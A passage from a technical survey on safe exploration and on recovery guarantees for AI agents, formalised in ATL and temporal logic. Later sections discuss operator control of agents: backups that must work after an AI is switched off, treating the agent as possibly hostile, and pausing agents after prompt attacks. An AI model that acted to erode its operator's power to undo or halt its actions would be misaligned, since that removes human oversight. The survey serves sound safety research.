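1. The state is safe with high probability. This is so if some state in the present set has a safety value that, even at the lowest estimate and after subtracting L times the distance, is at least h.
2. The agent can reach the state in one step from the present set.
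3. The agent can return from the state to the present set, passing only through states that satisfy the first test.

The third test uses a returnability operator, which takes a target set and adds every safe state with an action leading into that set. Applying the operator until the set stops changing is the same as the backward search for EF home, restricted to safe states. Possible return is enough here because each action has one known outcome.

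The first test also puts the quantifiers in the right order, because it requires a single way back that is safe in every world the agent still considers plausible. It does this by checking each path against the lowest safety values compatible with the measurements. The algorithm avoids the NP-hard problem because it takes the map of moves as given.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. (Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, so a small δ is cautious, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition a large one is.)

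Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres beside a crater. Within 525 measurements, it explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version without the return test soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version required a way back but did not account for the unknown safety values, so it treated every state as one the rover could return from and drove the rover over the edge of the crater. The agent therefore needs both tests. The experiment used narrower safety margins than the proof requires. Turchetta and colleagues note that these margins, like Moldovan and Abbeel's method, are meant to provide safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

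Learning about the entire safe area can waste time if the agent has a particular destination. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, which takes suggestions from an ordinary exploration algorithm and gathers only the evidence needed to judge them. GoOSE keeps the return test and applies its tests repeatedly between measurements. When existing evidence is enough to certify a whole chain of states, it therefore needs only one iteration, while SafeMDP would need one for each new state.

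### When the moves are random

When an action can have several outcomes, a path back does not guarantee return. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, study the case where outcomes are random and their probabilities are unknown. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent starts with a set of safe actions and a table of analogies. The table matches the outcomes of one action with those of another and limits how much their probabilities can differ. If the limit is zero, every step on the practice rope counts as evidence about the high one.

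The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but has to learn which ones lead to danger later. It counts an action as safe only if some policy would then return it to the initial safe set with probability one, without taking a dangerous action. This guarantee covers the whole run, however long. Roderick and colleagues contrast it with a guarantee that each step is safe with high probability, under which a dangerous action becomes certain over a long enough run.

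They also assume that every outcome that can occur has at least some minimum probability. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because no amount of practice can rule out a fall whose probability might be arbitrarily small. If any possible fall has a probability of at least 0.01 per step, a walker who could fall would do so within 459 steps with a probability of at least 99%, so 459 steps without a fall are good evidence that the walker cannot fall. The method also requires somebody to supply correct analogies before the agent starts.

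*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the returnability sets to random moves with known probabilities, while the safety values remain unknown. In its finite-state version, the return test is the strong cyclic search restricted to states the agent considers safe, so it certifies return with probability one.

Shinde and colleagues add a test for arrival. An agent that aims at one new state may land in another, so every state it might land in must also have a way back. They define return by a fixed sequence of actions, but the sets they compute suit an agent that sees where it has landed before it acts again. In continuous spaces they drop the return test to save computation, so the agent still tries to avoid unsafe states but may get stuck.

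Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, again assume that each move has one known outcome, and reduce the computing time needed for learning. Earlier methods estimated safety values with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however many there are. On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 cells, exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for the older method, and violated no safety constraints, compared with one violation for the older method. They also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the older one. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure can't be a count of distinct cells, and the claim that the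 method finds nearly three times as many safe states needs checking.

### A junction in the fog

An agent can also know exactly how its world works but not which state it is in. An unknown world is a special case, since the world's identity can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

Suppose a path P leads to one of two junctions, J or K, and the environment determines which. As before, H is home and X is the dead end.

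| Place | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| P, path | walk on | J or K |
| J, junction | turn left | H |
| J, junction | turn right | X |
| K, junction | turn left | X |
| K, junction | turn right | H |

An agent at P passes every test that assumes full information. The attractor search starts with H, adds J and K on the first pass and P on the second, so the agent can force its return within two steps. Return is therefore also possible and almost sure, and its probability meets any threshold. The policy "left at J, right at K" also makes AG EF home true in the closed loop from P, provided the agent stays at home once it arrives.

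Now suppose fog covers both junctions, so that they look the same. The agent has to treat them alike, and if it always turns the same way, it ends up at X from one of them. Tossing a coin gets it home with probability 0.5, and no policy can guarantee more. The arrows haven't changed, so the earlier tests don't detect the problem.

Logicians deal with this by restricting which strategies the agent may use. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) defines a uniform strategy as one that chooses the same action after any two histories that the agent can't tell apart. "Left at J, right at K" is not uniform in the fog. Jamroga and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of ATL, point out that including the fog in the model isn't enough to exclude such a strategy. That version's models record which states look alike, but the agents may still use non-uniform strategies,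 so in effect they have perfect information.

Even uniformity leaves room for luck. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes three readings of the claim that an agent has a strategy, and they give different answers in the fog:

| Reading | What must be true | At P | At J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a uniform strategy works | no | yes |
| De dicto | the agent knows that some uniform strategy works | no | yes |
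| De re | there is a uniform strategy that the agent knows works | no | no |

"Always turn left" is a uniform strategy, and at J it happens to work, so the first reading changes from false to true when the agent walks from P to J, although the agent has learned nothing useful. The second reading also becomes true, because the agent knows that one of the two turns must be right. If K had no way home, the second reading would be false at J, but the first would still be true.

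A designer who wants a recoverable agent needs the third reading. The de dicto and de re readings differ in the same way as Moldovan and Abbeel's two requirements, but with knowledge in place of probability.

The result is less severe if a wrong turn leads back to P instead of to X. In that world a fully informed agent could force its return from every state, and the reset property also holds. In the fog, no deterministic strategy forces return, because the environment can always send the agent to the junction where its next turn is wrong. But an agent that tosses a coin at each junction gets home with probability one, after two attempts on average, as long as the environment's choice of junction doesn't depend on the upcoming toss. The agent still can't guarantee its return by a deadline because of the fog, whereas in the world with the dead end it may never return.

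### Planning with sets of possible states

Planning researchers search for strategies that the agent can actually follow. In *Strong Planning under Partial Observability*, Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2006) look for conditional plans that succeed from any starting state and under any outcomes of actions, despite the limits on what the agent sees. Their algorithm searches through beliefs, which here are sets of states the agent might be in, without probabilities. An action changes the belief to the set of all states that might follow, and an observation splits it into smaller sets. The planner must find one good action for each belief and then a plan for every observation that might come next.

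In the fog, walking on from P produces the belief {J, K}. Turning left or right from there produces {H, X}, which includes a state other than home, so no strong plan exists. If the agent can read a signpost from close by, doing so splits {J, K} into {J} and {K}, and the plan "read the sign, then turn left at J or right at K" succeeds. A better sensor can restore forced return without changing the paths, and an agent that can force its return on a clear day may lose that ability if a sensor fails.

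An agent can sometimes do without observations, as with the four-state machine that has the synchronizing sequence 01010. An operator who doesn't know the machine's state starts with the belief {A, B, C, D}. The five inputs change this in turn to {A, B, D}, {B, C, D}, {A, D}, {C, D} and {D}, so the operator then knows the machine is in state D.

Bertoli and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. The difficulty is the number of beliefs, since a world with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is over a million for 20 states. Their planner represents these sets compactly and often ran orders of magnitude faster than its competitors, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

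The problem becomes harder in the same way when the agent knows its position but not which of several MDPs it is in. A policy for such a multiple-environment MDP gives almost-sure return if it succeeds with probability one in every candidate MDP. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives an example with three environments and three guesses, where each guess leads to the target in one environment and fails in the other two.

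*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for almost-sure return with two environments. It also shows that the agent may need memory or randomness. Suppose a hall has two doors, one that always opens and one that never does, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy that always tries the same door fails in one of the two environments, but an agent that alternates between the doors gets out in both.

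When there can be any number of environments, the gap in difficulty between checking possible return and checking almost-sure return widens. According to *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024), checking possible return is in NL, a class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because the computer can examine each environment separately. Checking almost-sure return is PSPACE-complete. The computer can't examine the environments separately in this case, because each action must suit every environment the agent hasn't yet ruled out.

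### Groups whose members see different things

The difficulty of checking rises most steeply when several agents have to bring about the return together. With full information, model checking is PTIME-complete for ATL and doubly exponential for ATL\*, as Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) list in *ATL\*AS*. If agents have imperfect information and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can check every ATL formula. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building games that simulate Turing machines, so a general checking algorithm could also tell whether any given machine runs forever, which no algorithm can do.

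This trouble doesn't arise with a single agent, because it needs to remember only the set of states it might be in to get home. In a group whose members see different things, each member must also consider what the others may have seen and what they may think it has seen. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) traces the undecidability of finding such distributed strategies to results by Peterson and Reif (1979) and Pnueli and Rosner (1990).

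The problem becomes decidable again if the agents have no memory, because a finite world then has only finitely many strategies to try. But this restriction can rule out a good way home, as it does for the agent in the hall with two doors. The problem is also decidable if the agents form a hierarchy in which each one observes at least as much as the one below it. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show how to extend decidability results for games of this kind to ATL\*.

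A robot and its remote operator form such a hierarchy if the operator receives everything the robot senses. They don't if the robot has readings it never transmits and the operator has a map the robot can't access. A designer can restore the hierarchy by having the robot transmit those readings, but the model must then assume that the radio link delivers them.

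## What recovery claims for AI agents guarantee

Companies now let AI agents edit files, run code and move money, so people need to know which of an agent's mistakes they can undo. Several recent proposals address this, but they use terms such as "recoverable" and "always possible" for quite different guarantees, mostly because they make different assumptions about other people, other programs and the agent itself.

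### Proofs about a world with people in it

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems in critical uses should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that it fails. The specification can bound the probability of reaching certain states, so a designer could require threshold return, such as getting home with probability at least 0.99.

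The verifier's result depends on how the world model represents each uncertain choice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against every behaviour in the set. If the set for the guard at G includes always refusing, an agent at G fails the 0.99 requirement. If every behaviour in the set gives at least a 0.01 chance that the guard opens the gate at each request, an agent that keeps asking passes.

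EF home also becomes a stricter test when behaviours are checked one at a time, as in module checking. If the guard always refuses, EF home is false at G, even though it is true on a graph that contains all his options.

A designer still shouldn't rely on EF home in this framework. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include too many possible effects rather than too few, where feasible. An extra outcome can make EF home true in the model when it is false in reality, as with the helicopter at X, but it can't do the same for forced return.

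Even a proof of forced return depends on the accuracy of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that meets an n-step specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 for a forced return within 100 steps and about 0.37 for one within 1,000. Forced return in the model therefore becomes threshold return in reality, with a higher bound when the return takes fewer steps. For almost-sure return without a deadline, the bound shrinks to zero and gives no assurance.

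Good models are easiest to build where engineers know or control the environment, as they do for some aircraft controllers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, but says that some of the models this approach would need, such as sound abstractions of physical laws, are still hard to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the AI system while it runs, in case the model is wrong, and disabling the system if the model's predictions start to fail. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they say the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about the road.

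The backup can succeed only if the AI leaves it enough room. A backup that needs 50 metres to stop a car can't stop it in time once the AI has driven to within 20 metres of a wall. In ATL terms, the backup needs AG⟨⟨backup⟩⟩F safe, meaning it can force the system into a safe state from any state the AI might reach. Proving that the AI meets its own specification doesn't establish this, because the backup has to work in the cases where the proof's assumptions have failed.

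### Finishing a task and recovering from it

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, use temporal logic more directly. They model a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools, and they list 30 properties such a system should have. One is that a reply from the host agent should be "always possible", which they write as EF reply.

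That formula is weaker than the description, which calls for AG EF reply, because it allows the system to later enter a state from which it can never reply. Both express possible return, with a reply in place of home, and the path to that reply may depend on outside help.

Another of their properties, AG(request → AF reply), is much stronger, because it requires a reply to every request on every path. A system that can never accept a request satisfies it trivially, so it is useful to check EF reply as well. The stronger property also depends on the other agents and tools, so Allegrini and colleagues include properties requiring every external call to end eventually, with either a result or a failure such as a timeout. If the host agent can impose the timeout itself, it can end a call that gets no response. Without a timeout, a reply is guaranteed only if the other agents and tools respond.

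A reply doesn't mean that anything has recovered. In this model, every sub-task eventually ends as completed, cancelled or in error, and the last two states are permanent. If home means "completed", AG EF home is false in any system where a sub-task can be cancelled or end in error. The labels also leave out the sub-task's effects on the world. In one of the paper's examples, a financial planner invests $1,000 for a user. If the user cancels just after the money leaves the account, the sub-task has ended properly but the money is still gone. Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but leave it to future work to derive models from real code and check them.

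*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies what an agent should do after an interruption or failure. In its example, an agent saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves a later edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. If a tool call then fails, an agent that restores its newest checkpoint resumes from B. It should instead resume from A, provided A's approval still applies and the rules permit a retry.

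Zhang and Liu define recoverability as the ability to select both a permitted action and a starting point supported by evidence, or to withhold automatic continuation when the rules require it. Even when a checkpoint is good, a retry may be unacceptable because the failed call might already have changed something outside the agent's control. They tested the idea with four deterministic challenges and 20 paired file challenges. An agent could restore a checkpoint exactly and finish the task even though the rules had excluded that checkpoint, so testing only the final document would miss the error.

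An agent can satisfy this definition by stopping, so recoverability in this sense doesn't imply forced return. To guard against an agent that always stops, Zhang and Liu require tests where the rules oblige it to continue. But for forced return, the rules would have to permit some continuing action after every failure, and those actions would have to lead to return whatever the environment did. An agent that meets the definition won't resume from the wrong place, provided the rules and checks are right, which the experiments took as given.

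### Transfers that nobody can reverse

Once a transfer on a public ledger such as Bitcoin's becomes final, no command can reverse it. The recipient may send the money back, but only by choosing to make a new transfer. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, therefore offers no guarantee of return and aims instead to control what happens before the agent acts.

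The system shows the user a preview of one specific transfer. Yin calls the outcome faithful if either nothing happens or exactly that transfer happens, exactly once. If R is the collection of transfers that actually take effect and τ is the one in the preview, the condition is

R = ∅ or R = {τ}.

A proof shows that seven safeguards ensure this even if the AI model chooses the wrong transfer, repeats its requests or misreads the outcome. For example, the software can't obtain the signing key until someone has confirmed the preview, and it checks the balance again just before signing. The proof assumes that this software is correct, that nobody has stolen the keys, that past ledger entries never change and that servers report the ledger's contents accurately. It doesn't cover whether the preview matches what the user wanted, so whoever confirms the preview must judge that.

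In one case, the system reported that a swap of 200 USDT, a digital token worth about a dollar, had failed when it had gone through, and a retry duplicated it. An agent in this position should retry only if the first transfer failed, but it can't tell whether it did. Yin's safeguards make the software report such outcomes as uncertain and forbid a retry until the agent has checked the ledger and found no sign of the transfer.

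This rule is incomplete because a transfer that is absent when the agent checks may still be queued and could take effect after the retry. The agent needs evidence that the first transfer can no longer happen, for example because it has expired.

Yin names three other limits. When an agent runs unattended, the system checks whether the agent may make transfers but not whether a particular transfer is correct, so an instruction to send one unit could become a transfer of ten. Protection against duplicate incoming requests lasts only 30 seconds. A multi-step plan may also stop partway, after a currency exchange but before the payment that was supposed to follow.

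In a test with 60 difficult prompts, Claude responded acceptably to 81.7% with the safeguards and 10.2% without them. The difference was smaller for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which scored 60.0% and 56.7%, because it usually declined to make the transfers even without safeguards. The versions without safeguards were run once on each prompt and didn't carry out any transfers, so their scores measure what the models tried to do. In the working system, some clients sent the word "false" as text, and a bug made the software treat any text as "true", so it accepted unconfirmed transfers as confirmed. The guarantee was correct in theory, but this bug violated its first assumption.

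### What "undo" requires of a tool

Most actions by AI agents are easier to undo than ledger transfers. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes, judging each action relative to a "principal", the party whose existing powers of recovery are in question. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the paper's criteria in terms of the guarantees of game theory and planning.

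| Class | Criterion | Nearest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | the action changes nothing outside the agent | no return needed |
| R1 | the principal can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | forced return |
| R2 | a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | forced return to a larger set of home states |
| R3 | recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | possible return |
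| R4 | nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | no return |

The match is only approximate. R3 also covers every change to access rights, passwords or physical objects, however easy it is to reverse, and unrecognised tools go into R4 by default. The classes also assume that tools work as requested, so R1 is forced return only if commands don't fail. R2 resembles a finite strong reversal budget, except that the agent may end in an acceptable state rather than exactly where it began.

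For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists, and the principal can get at it;
- the principal can write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the others. For example, an audit log may record what a file contained, but the agent may not have permission to restore the file.

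Waghmare and Sufi used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. The R1 labels seem unreliable, because when Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31 from R1, he put only two of the 150 in that class. His ratings aren't an independent check, since he is a co-author and mostly approved suggestions from an AI system. But many of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, and these assumptions separate forced return from possible return.

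Experiments with real tools also found conditions that a label can omit. Git, which tracks versions of files, has a standard command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes). The command worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a merge of two versions, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had added a later commit, the command removed that one instead of the agent's.

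The classes can also determine when an agent must ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under a policy that pauses before any action in R2 or above. In 29 runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The policy would have paused before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The policy would have caught the extra 11 because it treats web browsing as a possible leak of information. But it would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, or about 85%.

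### An overwritten file

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a shared document, then overwrites the original with a faulty version. The team wants the original back. The agent can write the saved copy over the faulty version, so this seems to be a clear case of forced return.

If an agent mistakenly overwrites a shared document, the original text is the right "home" state to return to only if nobody else edits the document in the meantime. If a colleague adds a paragraph after the overwrite, the agent can still restore the original text, but doing so deletes the new paragraph and leaves the team with a document it no longer wants. A better definition of home is a document without the agent's mistake but with everyone else's later work.

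Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file, using four versions of a small text. All three worked every time when nobody had edited the file since the agent. The results differed after a later edit:

| Method | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | erased the later work, 4 of 4 | erased the later work, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged | left the file alone, 4 of 4 | left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
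| Merge the changes | removed the mistake and kept the later work, 4 of 4 | left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

When the agent and a colleague have changed the same line, the saved copy doesn't show what the line should now say. The colleague has to decide, so return requires both of them. In ATL, ⟨⟨agent, colleague⟩⟩F home is true and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home is false. The agent also can't guarantee return alone if only an administrator can open the backup, or if the agent has lost permission to edit the document. EF home remains true in all three cases, even though someone else can refuse to help.

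Timing matters as well. A colleague might make another edit after the agent has prepared its merged version but before it has saved it. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test this, because in their experiments each edit finished before the next began. One solution is for the agent to lock the document while it works, which makes return forced again if the merge succeeds. (An agent that never released the lock would be obstructing its colleagues, which a non-conflicting strategy must not do.)

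Another solution is a conditional write, which succeeds only if the document hasn't changed since the agent last read it. If colleagues make unrelated edits at random moments, and each attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of avoiding them, an agent that keeps trying succeeds with probability one. This is almost-sure return, as with the jammed door. The guarantee fails if a program edits the document just before every write, since every attempt is then blocked, as with the guard who always refuses.

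Suppose the document lists a supplier's bank account, the agent's version contains the wrong number, and an accountant pays the wrong person before the agent restores the text. Restoring the text doesn't reverse the payment. If home requires that nobody has paid the wrong account, even EF home is false, and the team can only seek compensation. A refund may be certain if the bank guarantees one on request for a fixed fee. Otherwise it depends on the recipient. If the faulty version had revealed someone's medical history, neither a refund nor deleting the text would make readers forget what they had read.

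Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, the principal decides whether compensation is acceptable. That is reasonable when the principal bears the loss, but here the accountant or the unpaid supplier might bear it, and a settlement that suits the principal may not suit them. They should have a say in whether the compensation is acceptable.

The agent could have avoided most of these problems by preparing its edit as a private draft. Until it publishes the draft, nobody else can build on the mistake or act on it, and the agent can guarantee a return to the state before the edit by deleting the draft.

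### The agent or the operator

So far, the agent has been the one restoring the document, but the people responsible for an AI agent may care more about whether they can restore the document themselves. In ATL, the claim that the agent can restore it is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home, and the claim that the operator can is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F home. The second must hold whatever everyone except the operator does, so the agent counts as part of the environment and may be mistaken, broken or hostile. The comparison that follows is an inference from the definitions of ATL.

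An agent may be able to force a document's return to a saved version when its operator can't, and vice versa. Suppose the agent can edit both the document and the saved copies. The agent can force a return by writing a copy back, but the operator can't, because the agent might delete every copy first. Now suppose only the operator can open the storage that holds the copies, and the operator can also block the agent's access to the document. The operator can then force a return by blocking the agent and restoring a copy. The agent no longer can, because it needs the operator to supply the copy.

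Waghmare and Sufi's classes also depend on who the principal is, so a label is incomplete without a named principal. Replacing the document could be in R1 for an operator with a private backup and in R3 for an agent that has to ask for it.

Even when ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home holds, the agent may not return, because the formula means only that a successful strategy exists, and the agent may not follow it. For example, an agent that overwrote a document because it misunderstood its instructions may not see anything to correct. The claim is most useful for failures that the agent can recognise, such as a tool call that returns an error.

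Yin's system already places very little trust in the AI model. The proof lets the model choose any transfer and repeat any request, so the model is in effect part of the environment. The software that holds the signing key provides the guarantee. The backup that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend has a similar role, since it must work after the main AI has been switched off.

An operator can reverse a mistake only after noticing it, and an agent can make thousands of changes before a person reads the first alert. Zhang and Liu report that evidence held independently of the agent's software can expose a breach of the rules even after the action has taken effect. This evidence helps the operator find out what happened, but it may be too late to reverse the action. A recovery guarantee for the operator therefore has to cover everything the agent could do before the operator responds.

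For an agent that can send emails or payments, AG⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F home is usually too strong a requirement, because nobody can take back a message that someone has read. Requiring the operator's approval before each such action doesn't make the formula true, since the A covers every possible choice, including the operator's approval of a bad action. A suitable formula is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F home, which means that the operator has a strategy for keeping the power to return home, whatever the agent does. One such strategy is to refuse every irreversible action. The operator can still knowingly give up that power by approving a payment, but the agent can't give it up for them.

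The operator's definition of home needs the same care as the agent's. An operator who restores last week's backup of a shared drive can reliably remove everything the agent did, along with a week of other people's work. Those people are part of the environment in the formula, so the formula protects their work only if the definition of home includes that work.
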